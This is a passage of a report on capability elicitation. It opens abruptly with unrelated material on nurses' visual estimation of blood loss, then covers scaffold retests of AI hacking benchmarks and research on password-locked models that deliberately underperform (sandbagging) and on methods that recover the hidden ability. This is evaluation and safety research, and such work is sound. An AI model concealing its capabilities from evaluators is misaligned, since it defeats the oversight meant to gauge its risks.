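Srilar, Choktanasiri and colleagues taught similar rules to 60 nurses in Bangkok (*The Retention of Accuracy of Visual Estimation of Blood Loss by Qualified Nurses*, 2009). On one type of 30 cm square swab, 25 ml of blood covers about half the surface, 50 ml covers three-quarters and 75 ml covers all of it. At 100 ml the swab drips. Nurses passed the test if they came within 20% of the true volume at three or more of six stations. Immediately after the lesson, 85% passed. The pass rate fell to 78% after one month and 70% after three.

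Srilar and colleagues concluded that the skill had lasted, because the decline was not statistically significant (P = 0.13). But nine fewer nurses passed at three months than on the first test, and a study of 60 people could miss a real decline of that size. The nurses also estimated blood loss in their daily work, which may have helped them remember. They took no test before the lesson, so the results don't show how much they learned from it.

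Clinicians can consult a picture guide while they estimate, instead of relying on memory. Cumming and Martinez-Taboada's participants judged five scenes, then judged them again with labelled photographs beside them. The median error went from 27 ml too low to 13 ml too high. The guide helped most with the complicated scenes, but for 105 ml in a kidney dish, the median estimate went from 5 ml too low to 35 ml too high. Gerdessen and colleagues found no clear improvement from picture guides across the studies they reviewed. In *The MAR method versus the visual estimation method in predicting external blood loss*, students who used a rule-of-thumb method did not differ significantly from those who judged by eye, and both groups underestimated 750 ml.

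### Measuring the blood

Hospitals can avoid much of this guesswork by weighing the soaked materials, subtracting their dry weight and counting each gram as about one millilitre of blood. Ponterio and colleagues cite a comparison in which weighing was off by an average of 4% and visual estimates by 35%. Weighing can still be wrong because it counts amniotic fluid, or fluid used to rinse a wound, as blood. For births, staff can place a bag with volume markings under the mother, but Gerdessen and colleagues report that the readings still differ significantly from the true volume.

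A newer method uses a smartphone application that calculates blood loss from photographs of sponges and canisters. Gerdessen and colleagues pooled studies that checked methods of estimating blood loss against a laboratory technique, in which technicians rinse the blood out of the materials and measure its haemoglobin. The correlation with the laboratory result was 0.61 for visual estimates, 0.77 for weighing and 0.93 for the application, and the average bias was 457, 326 and 58 ml respectively. These biases are positive, so they don't support the idea that clinicians generally estimate too low during surgery. The application cannot measure blood outside the sponges and canisters, so staff still have to estimate a pool on the floor by eye.

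## Later teams that retested the same models

AI testers can't directly measure a model's full capability to check whether a score is too low. The closest substitute is for a second team to test the same model on the same tasks and try to beat the first team's score. If the second team gets a higher valid score, the first score was too low by at least the difference, allowing for chance variation. If it doesn't, the first team may have found everything the model could do on those tasks, or both teams may have missed the same capabilities.

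Retests in 2024 had mixed results. One research group worked hard to improve GPT-4's scaffold but gained little. Two others retested models whose published hacking scores had looked reassuringly low, and raised some of those scores to nearly 100%.

### METR's work on GPT-4

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, wanted to know how large a safety margin evaluators should add for improvements somebody might make to a model after the test. In *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, METR (2024) compared a series of agents on 195 tasks from 12 families, including programming puzzles, broken servers, web research and estimation questions.

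The series began with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. In a simple scaffold with a command line and Python, it succeeded 5 ± 2% of the time. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded 30 ± 6% of the time in the same scaffold. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points (the rounded scores differ by 25), about as much as it gained by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

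METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. It first switched to the tool-calling format that OpenAI had trained the model to use, then added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second copy, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. This agent succeeded 38 ± 6% of the time. The gain of 8 percentage points was not statistically significant.

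The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the interval for the gain would be roughly 8 ± 8.5 points. METR's result is therefore compatible with no gain or a gain of 16 points, which would matter to anyone setting a safety margin.

The experiment took two precautions that some later retests lacked. METR had developed its agents on other tasks, so the 38% doesn't include any benefit from tuning the scaffold to the test. It also gave each agent 500,000 tokens per task, and scores levelled off before the agents reached that limit.

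METR said the 26-point figure may be too high because its staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and had chosen tasks partly because they expected these agents to perform differently on them. It said the 8-point figure may be too low because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted public service and left out some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. Also, few of the tasks were dangerous, and OpenAI may have done less to improve the model on dangerous tasks, which would leave outsiders more room to improve it. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent.

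A poorly chosen scaffold can easily lower a model's score. METR also ran two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. An evaluator who had picked either one would have underestimated GPT-4 without any obvious sign of the error.

### Converting gains into training compute

Eight points on METR's tasks can't be compared directly with eight points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement, and it takes four steps to calculate:

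1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that scores p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one of their examples, researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each problem in a test of mathematical word problems, used a fine-tuned copy of the model to rate them, and submitted the highest-rated one. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better than one with 175 billion parameters without it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning the rater took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering a question took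 about 200 times as much compute as before.

Often no larger model is available for comparison, so researchers have to estimate the gain by extrapolation. In another mathematics experiment, 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of training the rater raised it by 8. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

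Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. The AI Security Institute repeats the claim, based on this measure, that elicitation can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. Fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

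These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They worked from papers that introduced new techniques, and researchers seldom publish techniques that failed. The gains also vary enormously with the task. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 times on tests of following instructions, but none on many other language tests. One estimate, a gain of about 400 times for an agent that searches through many possible actions, came from a line drawn through two data points. They also didn't know how large the combined gain from several enhancements would be.

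We can use the same arithmetic to put METR's results on this scale, very approximately. Davidson and colleagues use common estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. If that increase raised scores on METR's tasks by about 26 points, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, and METR's 8-point improvement had a gain of 10^(8/26), or about 2. So when METR received the model, it already had most of the improvement that elicitation could bring. The surveyed techniques often started from models without that training, which may be one reason their gains look larger.

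### InterCode-CTF from 40% to 100%

The evidence for large gaps comes mostly from capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises that an agent solves by finding a hidden string. InterCode-CTF contains 100 of these tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. The first published test, *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), gave GPT-4 a plain prompt and at most ten turns per task. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, all within four turns. Yang and colleagues took the lack of later successes as a sign that GPT-4 could not change its approach when the first one failed, and concluded that language agents could not yet carry out multi-step security tasks without additional help.

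In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 tasks. In September, EnIGMA's developers reported that their scaffold, which has specially designed interactive tools, had solved 72 of 100. In December, a team at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that a simpler design had solved 81 of 85 (95%) (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*).

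The teams used different models, selections of tasks and numbers of attempts, so these four scores can't simply be read as progress in elicitation. Palisade left out 15 tasks that its agents had no way to solve, mostly because the tasks relied on unavailable web pages. When Palisade ran GPT-4 in the original scaffold on the remaining 85, the model solved 40, the same number Yang and colleagues had reported. Removing the impossible tasks alone therefore raises the score from 40% to 47%.

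Palisade's other results make it possible to separate the effect of the better model from that of the better elicitation. All figures in this table cover the same 85 tasks.

| Model | Scaffold | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4 | Original | 1 | 40 |
| o1-preview | Original | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | Original | 10 | 53 |
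| GPT-4o | Palisade's | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | Palisade's | 5 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with o1-preview for planning | Palisade's | 5 | 71 |

GPT-4o went from solving 26 tasks to solving 79 without any change to the model. Allowing it ten attempts in the original scaffold added 17 tasks, and switching to Palisade's scaffold, with half as many attempts, added another 36. o1-preview, a better model, solved 23 more tasks than GPT-4o in the original scaffold. In Palisade's scaffold, having o1-preview write the plans added only two, though the team never tried using it for the whole process. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, also used o1-preview's plans and solved far more tasks in Palisade's scaffold than GPT-4o did in the original.

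Palisade's changes to the scaffold were ordinary. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five steps and cut each result to 500 characters. Palisade kept the whole history and allowed 3,500 characters per result. The team also installed programs that the model had tried to use, raised the limit from ten turns to 30, added a planning step, and used ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. When they undid these changes one at a time, no single one proved decisive. The model solved 4 fewer tasks with the ten-turn limit and 3 fewer without the planning step. The largest drop, 8 tasks, came from turning off a feature that made the model write its commands in a format the scaffold could read reliably.

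Two things may have inflated Palisade's score. The models had probably seen some of the answers in training. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those may have been easy. Nine tasks can't account for an increase of 53, and remembered answers would also have raised GPT-4o's score in the original scaffold. The team also spent weeks improving the agent on the same 85 tasks it used for its reported score, so the design may suit those tasks better than others.

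In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) later described this as an increase from 40% to 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of work. However, the 40% was GPT-4's score. GPT-4o started at about 30% in a single attempt or about 50% in ten, so it rose about 62 points from the first baseline and 42 from the second.

InterCode-CTF can no longer show whether testers underestimate leading models. Doroshenko, whose newsletter collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 100% on the first attempt, with a budget of two million tokens. Harder benchmarks still leave room for higher scores. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* describes a 2025 agent that solved 18 of 200 university-level challenges, compared with 8 for the benchmark's own baseline. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier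 Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* compared ten newer models on the same 200 challenges and found that a system with more than 100 preinstalled security tools raised scores by 9.5 points. Automatically written prompts and tips for each category of challenge often lowered scores.

### Project Naptime

Google's security research team, Project Zero, ran a similar retest six months before Palisade's. In April 2024 Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark in which a model must find and trigger faults in small programs. Meta's researchers concluded from the low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Project Zero's Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought the test was unrealistically hard because it gave the model a program's entire source code and asked for an answer at once, with no room to reason or try anything out.

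They ran the same benchmark with Naptime, a scaffold they had been developing since mid-2023. It gave the model tools for reading code, running scripts and examining the program as it ran. Each attempt allowed up to 16 steps, and every solution was checked automatically. They also reran Meta's prompt with more attempts, to separate the scaffold's effect from that of extra attempts. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, on one of the two groups of tests.

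| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The scaffold helped GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro far more than the additional attempts did, but it barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models can't reliably combine so many steps and tools in one attempt. But part of the smaller models' difficulty was that the prompt didn't include the goal. After Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

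Glazunov and Brand's other headline result, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on a second group of tests, is less impressive than it first appears. The 0.76 was GPT-4 Turbo's score after 20 attempts, but Meta had given that model 0.16, not 0.24. Some of the increase came from a more reliable way of detecting success, which raised the score under Meta's own prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. The models had also found an easy route to success that the tests' designers had not intended. After they closed that route and used the better detection for both prompts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 with Meta's prompt and 0.32 with Naptime on a single attempt. After 20 attempts, the scores were 0.32 and 0.55. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime on a single attempt, scoring 0.22 against 0.27 with Meta's prompt.

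The remaining gain is real but much smaller than the headline figure, which shows that one retest can both correct an underestimate and introduce an overestimate. Glazunov and Brand found the unintended route because they read the results closely after scores had gone up, when testers have the least reason to be suspicious.

### Poor starting points and good ones

The teams' different starting points help explain why METR's gain was small and the gains on hacking tasks were large. METR's simplest agent already had a command line, Python, a generous token budget and a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The original InterCode scaffold cut off most of what the model needed to read, and Meta's prompt ruled out reasoning. Palisade and Project Zero were largely removing these obstacles. Once Palisade had removed them, each further refinement let the model solve only a few more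 tasks, much like METR's refinements.

Allowing several attempts explains another part of the difference. A capture-the-flag agent can usually check whether it has found the right string, so five attempts would help a real attacker as much as they raise the benchmark score. METR's tasks did not let an agent submit several answers and learn which was right. They were also more varied, and a tool that helps with cryptography does not help with an estimation question.

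The size of the elicitation gap therefore depends heavily on how well the first team did its work. A 60-point gap shows that the first evaluation was poor, but a competent evaluation of the same model wouldn't necessarily be 60 points too low, and METR's result gives some reason to doubt that it would. However, both low hacking scores came from published papers that drew conclusions about what language models could do, and readers had no higher scores to compare them with.

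### Prize money for outside teams

Petrov and Volkov asked whether many teams could do better than one. In March 2025 Palisade and Hack The Box, a security training company, held a 48-hour competition with 20 capture-the-flag challenges and $7,500 in prizes for AI teams. More than 400 teams registered, most of them human. Seven AI agents took part. Four of them solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best ranked 20th overall.

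The teams' effort had surprisingly little to do with their results:

| Agent | Development work | Challenges solved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours on a custom scaffold | 19 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours adapting existing scaffolds and prompts | 19 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Commercial coding agent with a prompt for capture-the-flag tasks | 19 |
| Palisade's ReAct&Plan | The agent from the InterCode-CTF study | 14 |

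Almost every challenge was solved, though, so the test could not have shown how much the additional hours helped. The organisers had set the difficulty so that ReAct&Plan would solve about half the challenges. It solved 70%, which suggests that its success on InterCode-CTF did not come only from being fitted to those tasks. But it also means that the organisers had underestimated their own agent, and they underestimated the other teams' agents by even more.

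In a harder competition later that month, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5 and its ReAct&Plan agent solved 2. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which their scaffolds could not do. A team that had run only Palisade's agents would have reported a best score of 8%, although CAI reached 32%.

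The agents did not all use the same model, so neither competition strictly measures an elicitation gap. Claude Code runs on Anthropic's models, while Palisade had designed ReAct&Plan around OpenAI's. Recruiting a crowd is also harder than the prize suggests. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for offensive security, and none accepted, though CAI's developers volunteered. If they had won the entire $7,500, they would have earned $15 an hour for their 500 hours of work. The prize attracted work that people had already done or did for other reasons, and an evaluator who needs an answer about a particular model by a particular date can't count on such work being available.

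### Better models and better scaffolds

Models have improved a lot since these experiments, and a stronger model might need less help from its scaffold. METR tested this in February 2026, partly because critics suspected that its plain scaffolds were holding models back. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Jurkovic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into. Jurkovic then compared the models' time horizons with METR's earlier measurements in ReAct and a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

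Neither commercial agent did significantly better. Jurkovic estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the comparison. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so METR's scaffold may have been better for GPT-5.

Jurkovic looked for faults that might have held the commercial agents back. In some runs the scorer had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so Jurkovic rescored those. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving when it reached its limit of 8 million tokens, but a preliminary result with 32 million was barely different. One likely reason for the tie is that Claude Code and Codex are designed for a person to check on them occasionally. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was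 present. Jurkovic thinks that better instructions, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might moderately improve the commercial agents.

METR had found no major improvement in earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max either. This is good evidence that METR isn't overlooking a scaffold that would substantially raise its scores. The tests provide less evidence about methods that neither METR nor the two companies use, and none about fine-tuning.

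Other comparisons from 2026 give mixed results on whether scaffolds matter less for better models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with OpenCode, a full commercial-style scaffold, on 300 software repair tasks. OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. This drop, from about 18 tasks to 8, is small enough to be chance. With a series of DeepSeek models, the advantage did not fall steadily.

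A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), shows a similar pattern in published scores on software repair. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on its scaffold, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, taken together, ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. The best scaffold left about 20% fewer failures than the worst for GPT-4o and about 16% fewer for Claude, which are similar shares.

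Starace tested the question directly in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), using five models and three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Starace had predicted on record that scaffolds would matter less for the leading models, but the prediction was wrong. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points, and that the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions. It also cites work by Hu and colleagues, who found that a better scaffold helped stronger models less on software repair but more on open-ended programming.

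GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to use Naptime's tools, while strong models gain little on tasks they can already solve with a simple loop and more on harder ones. A scaffold may help most with tasks just beyond what the model can do without it, which would explain these results. If so, the gap moves to harder tasks as models improve, rather than closing. Those are the tasks where a dangerous capability would first appear and where evaluators have the fewest earlier results to compare with. The evidence is still limited, since most of it comes from a few models and from tasks unrelated to misuse.

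A correction factor would not help, because adding a fixed number of points to every score would leave the models in the same order, and that order can depend on the scaffold. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 combinations of model and scaffold in which the ranking of the models reversed from one scaffold to another.

Elicitation may at least be getting easier. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger AI model wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that averaged 0.488 across four benchmarks without one. The scaffolds raised this score by an average of 0.275 on test questions the stronger model had not seen. With the best scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini outscored the full GPT-5.4 without one. Some of the gain came from turning the reasoning into fixed program steps, so it is debatable how much of it reflects the small model's own capability. The distinction hardly matters for an actor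 who can use both models, although such an actor might just use the stronger one. A scaffold designed by people still did better where the reasoning was hard to reduce to fixed steps.

Evaluators can also build a retest into the original evaluation. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) ran 50 capture-the-flag challenges in both the researchers' own scaffold and one from the company that had written the challenges. The scores should differ if one scaffold is faulty, but they will agree if both miss the same ability. Only a test on a model whose hidden abilities are known in advance could reveal that shared error.

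## Models trained to hide a known ability

To test an elicitation method, AI researchers train a model to hide an ability, then measure how much of it the method recovers. These experiments also help evaluators prepare for models that may deliberately underperform.

### Making a locked model and scoring the recovery

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced models that do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. They made the one for programming problems in four steps:

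1. They fine-tuned Deepseek-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, on solutions written by GPT-4. This gave them a strong model.
2. They fine-tuned a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong one. It remained a poor programmer, but it now made a real attempt at each problem.
3. They built a training set that paired prompts containing the password with the strong model's answers, and prompts without it with the weak model's answers. The password was an ordinary sentence at the beginning and end of the prompt. Most of the weak examples had some other sentence there, so the model had to learn to respond to one sentence in particular.
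4. They trained a fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder on this set.

The resulting model programs well with the password and about as badly as Pythia-1B without it. The researchers then try to restore the better performance without the password, and test the model on problems they kept out of all training.

Let U be the model's score with the password, L its score without the password before elicitation, and E its score without the password afterwards. The recovery fraction is

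R = (E − L) / (U − L)

Suppose the unlocked model scores 80%, the locked model 20%, and the locked model after elicitation 65%. Elicitation has recovered 45 of the 60 points lost to locking, so R is 75%. An evaluator who reported 65% would still underestimate the model's ability by 15 points.

R can exceed 100% because of random error or because U is only the score with the password, which better elicitation might raise. R is negative if the method makes the model worse. It is unreliable when the gap between the locked and unlocked scores is small. A 3-point error in E changes R by 5 percentage points in the example above, but by 30 if the unlocked score is 30% and the locked score is 20%.

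### Unlocking with demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks:

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

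They first tried fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Their answers are single letters, so each demonstration probably gives the model less information and is easier to memorise.

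The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a model of middling ability. The locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below their results with the password, however many answers they trained on. In explaining mistakes, training on good reference explanations still left a large gap. Training on the strong model's own explanations closed it, so the locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

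Fine-tuning on demonstrations from human experts may not bring out a model's full ability if the model is better at the task than they are. Greenblatt and colleagues think the same problem weakens one of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

Training a model on demonstrations of one kind of problem often unlocked its ability to solve other kinds. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from one area, such as algebra, recovered as much performance in the other areas as demonstrations drawn from all areas. Results for multiple-choice questions varied by subject. When one model had locks on both programming and mathematics, training on either also unlocked the other. This worked even when each subject had its own password, though those locks were weaker to begin with. An evaluator might therefore be able to reveal what a model can do on dangerous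 problems by training it on harmless ones.

### Rewards without demonstrations

When testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems, a scorer marks the answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers per round, fine-tuned it on 64 of the best, and repeated this for 50 rounds.

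Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in writing programs and explaining mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, and so hardly ever produced a correct solution to learn from. It also failed on models locked into producing random text.

Reinforcement learning depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. A model that solves one problem in a hundred gives about six correct answers in a round of 640, but a model that solves one in 100,000 will probably finish all 50 rounds without any. A tester who used only reinforcement learning could easily conclude that the mathematics model lacked an ability that the password would have revealed at once. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, because the model then succeeded often enough to learn from the rewards.

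### A lock on the model's internal activity

An ordinary password lock trains only the text a model produces. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, added a method called circuit-breaking, which also trains the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to differ when the password is missing. They hid answers to multiple-choice questions in some models and the ability to write programs in others, then compared fine-tuning with other elicitation techniques, including these:

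- Few-shot prompting puts several solved examples in the prompt.
- Prefilling writes the opening words of the model's answer for it, for instance a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer.
- Activation steering changes the activations while the model is working, usually by adding the same fixed pattern each time.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability from models with either kind of lock, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from circuit-broken models. Combinations of techniques tended to do better than single ones. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended that evaluators fine-tune whenever they can.

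Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, later tested the same kinds of technique on multiple-choice models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers. Noise injection adds random numbers to a model's parameters, in the hope of disrupting the lock more than the ability. The last row shows their own method, which adjusts only selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another.

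| Technique | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Few-shot prompting (five examples) | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise injection | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

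Guessing among four options would give 25%. The models had learned to answer wrongly without the password, so scores well below 25% suggest the lock was still working.

No technique was reliable on all four models. Few-shot prompting did best on the first model but poorly on the third, where prefilling reached 61%. A tester who knew only one of these techniques could have missed an ability that the other would have revealed with almost no effort.

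Fine-tuning did worse than prompting on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the advice from *The Elicitation Game*. The likely reason is too little training. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, and if they did the same here, the low scores fit the earlier finding that multiple-choice questions need hundreds. More demonstrations also helped in their tests of Qwen3-32B prompted to answer wrongly. Going from four demonstrations to 16 raised its average MMLU score from 64% to 74% and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 19 points to 2.

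### A second attempt at steering

Fine-tuning did far better in Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They locked eleven models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on grade-school science questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap in each.

They also found that steering can work if it sets the activations to the right place instead of pushing them by a fixed amount. They first compared a model's activations with and without the password to find the direction v in which the two differ. They then replaced each activation h with

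h − (h · v)v + t·v

where v has length 1. The middle term removes the activation's current position along v, and the last term puts it at t, the average position when the model has the password.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Accuracy hardly changed until the activation had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, a common form of steering, moves it only 29% of the way, so it did little for this model. The table compares the methods on five of the eleven models and gives recovery as a percentage of the gap.

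| Model | Fine-tuning | Position set to unlocked value | Position set to zero | Noise injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 102 | 98 | 34 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92 | 96 | 68 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90 | 98 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 |

The second column overstates how well the new method would work in practice, because finding the unlocked value requires the password, which an evaluator wouldn't have. Without it, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance. Examples of the unlocked model answering questions on a safe subject can help. With a few examples from science, they recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on questions about hazardous knowledge. But a direction learned from a model prompted to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing from a password-locked model.

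Le and colleagues repeated the test on models released with *The Elicitation Game*. Their steering method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two password-locked Mistral models, but only 44% in a Gemma model. On a circuit-broken model, scoring by which answer letter the model favoured overstated the recovery, putting it at 89%. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the method recovered only 35% of the gap with coherent text.

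They also built their own circuit-broken models. No method they tried on these, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. The models still had the ability, since the password brought accuracy to within 4 points of the original model's. So a known ability can stay hidden even after fine-tuning. Hofstätter and colleagues did recover the ability by fine-tuning their circuit-broken models, and the two teams may have differed in how they built the lock or how hard they trained against it.

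### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When a model's score rises from 20% to 65% after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one, and knowing the training method isn't enough to tell which. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original behaviour may only make existing abilities appear more often.

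One way to tell them apart is to ask how much information the training supplied. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. They record how badly the model predicts each training answer just before it learns from it, which gives a cost ℓᵢ for each of n answers. They then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model, at an average of L each:

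EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

Suppose encoding four training answers takes 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the finished model needs 0.5 bits per new answer. The training answers take 5 bits in total, while four new answers would take 2, so the excess description length is 3 bits. That is enough information to select one of eight things a model already knows how to do, but hardly enough for it to learn to program.

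Donoway and colleagues note, for example, that "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?" One demonstration can show the model which kind of reply to give, which may be why a single example unlocked so much in the 2024 experiments. Models also pick up the required answer format early in training, which can look like a gain in ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

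*Bits That Count* tested the idea across several model families, with controlled experiments on whether a model already had relevant knowledge. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found something similar in ordinary models with no lock. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. That percentage isn't quite the same as R, because the upper score came from fine-tuning rather than from an ability known in advance, and the full fine-tuning may have taught the model some new things.

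Another control is to train on one set of facts and test on a different set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used it on models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to remove knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on some of the supposedly removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning had not supplied the tested facts, most of the knowledge must have remained in the model. The method suits isolated facts better than skills, because practice at solving one equation can teach a model to solve another.

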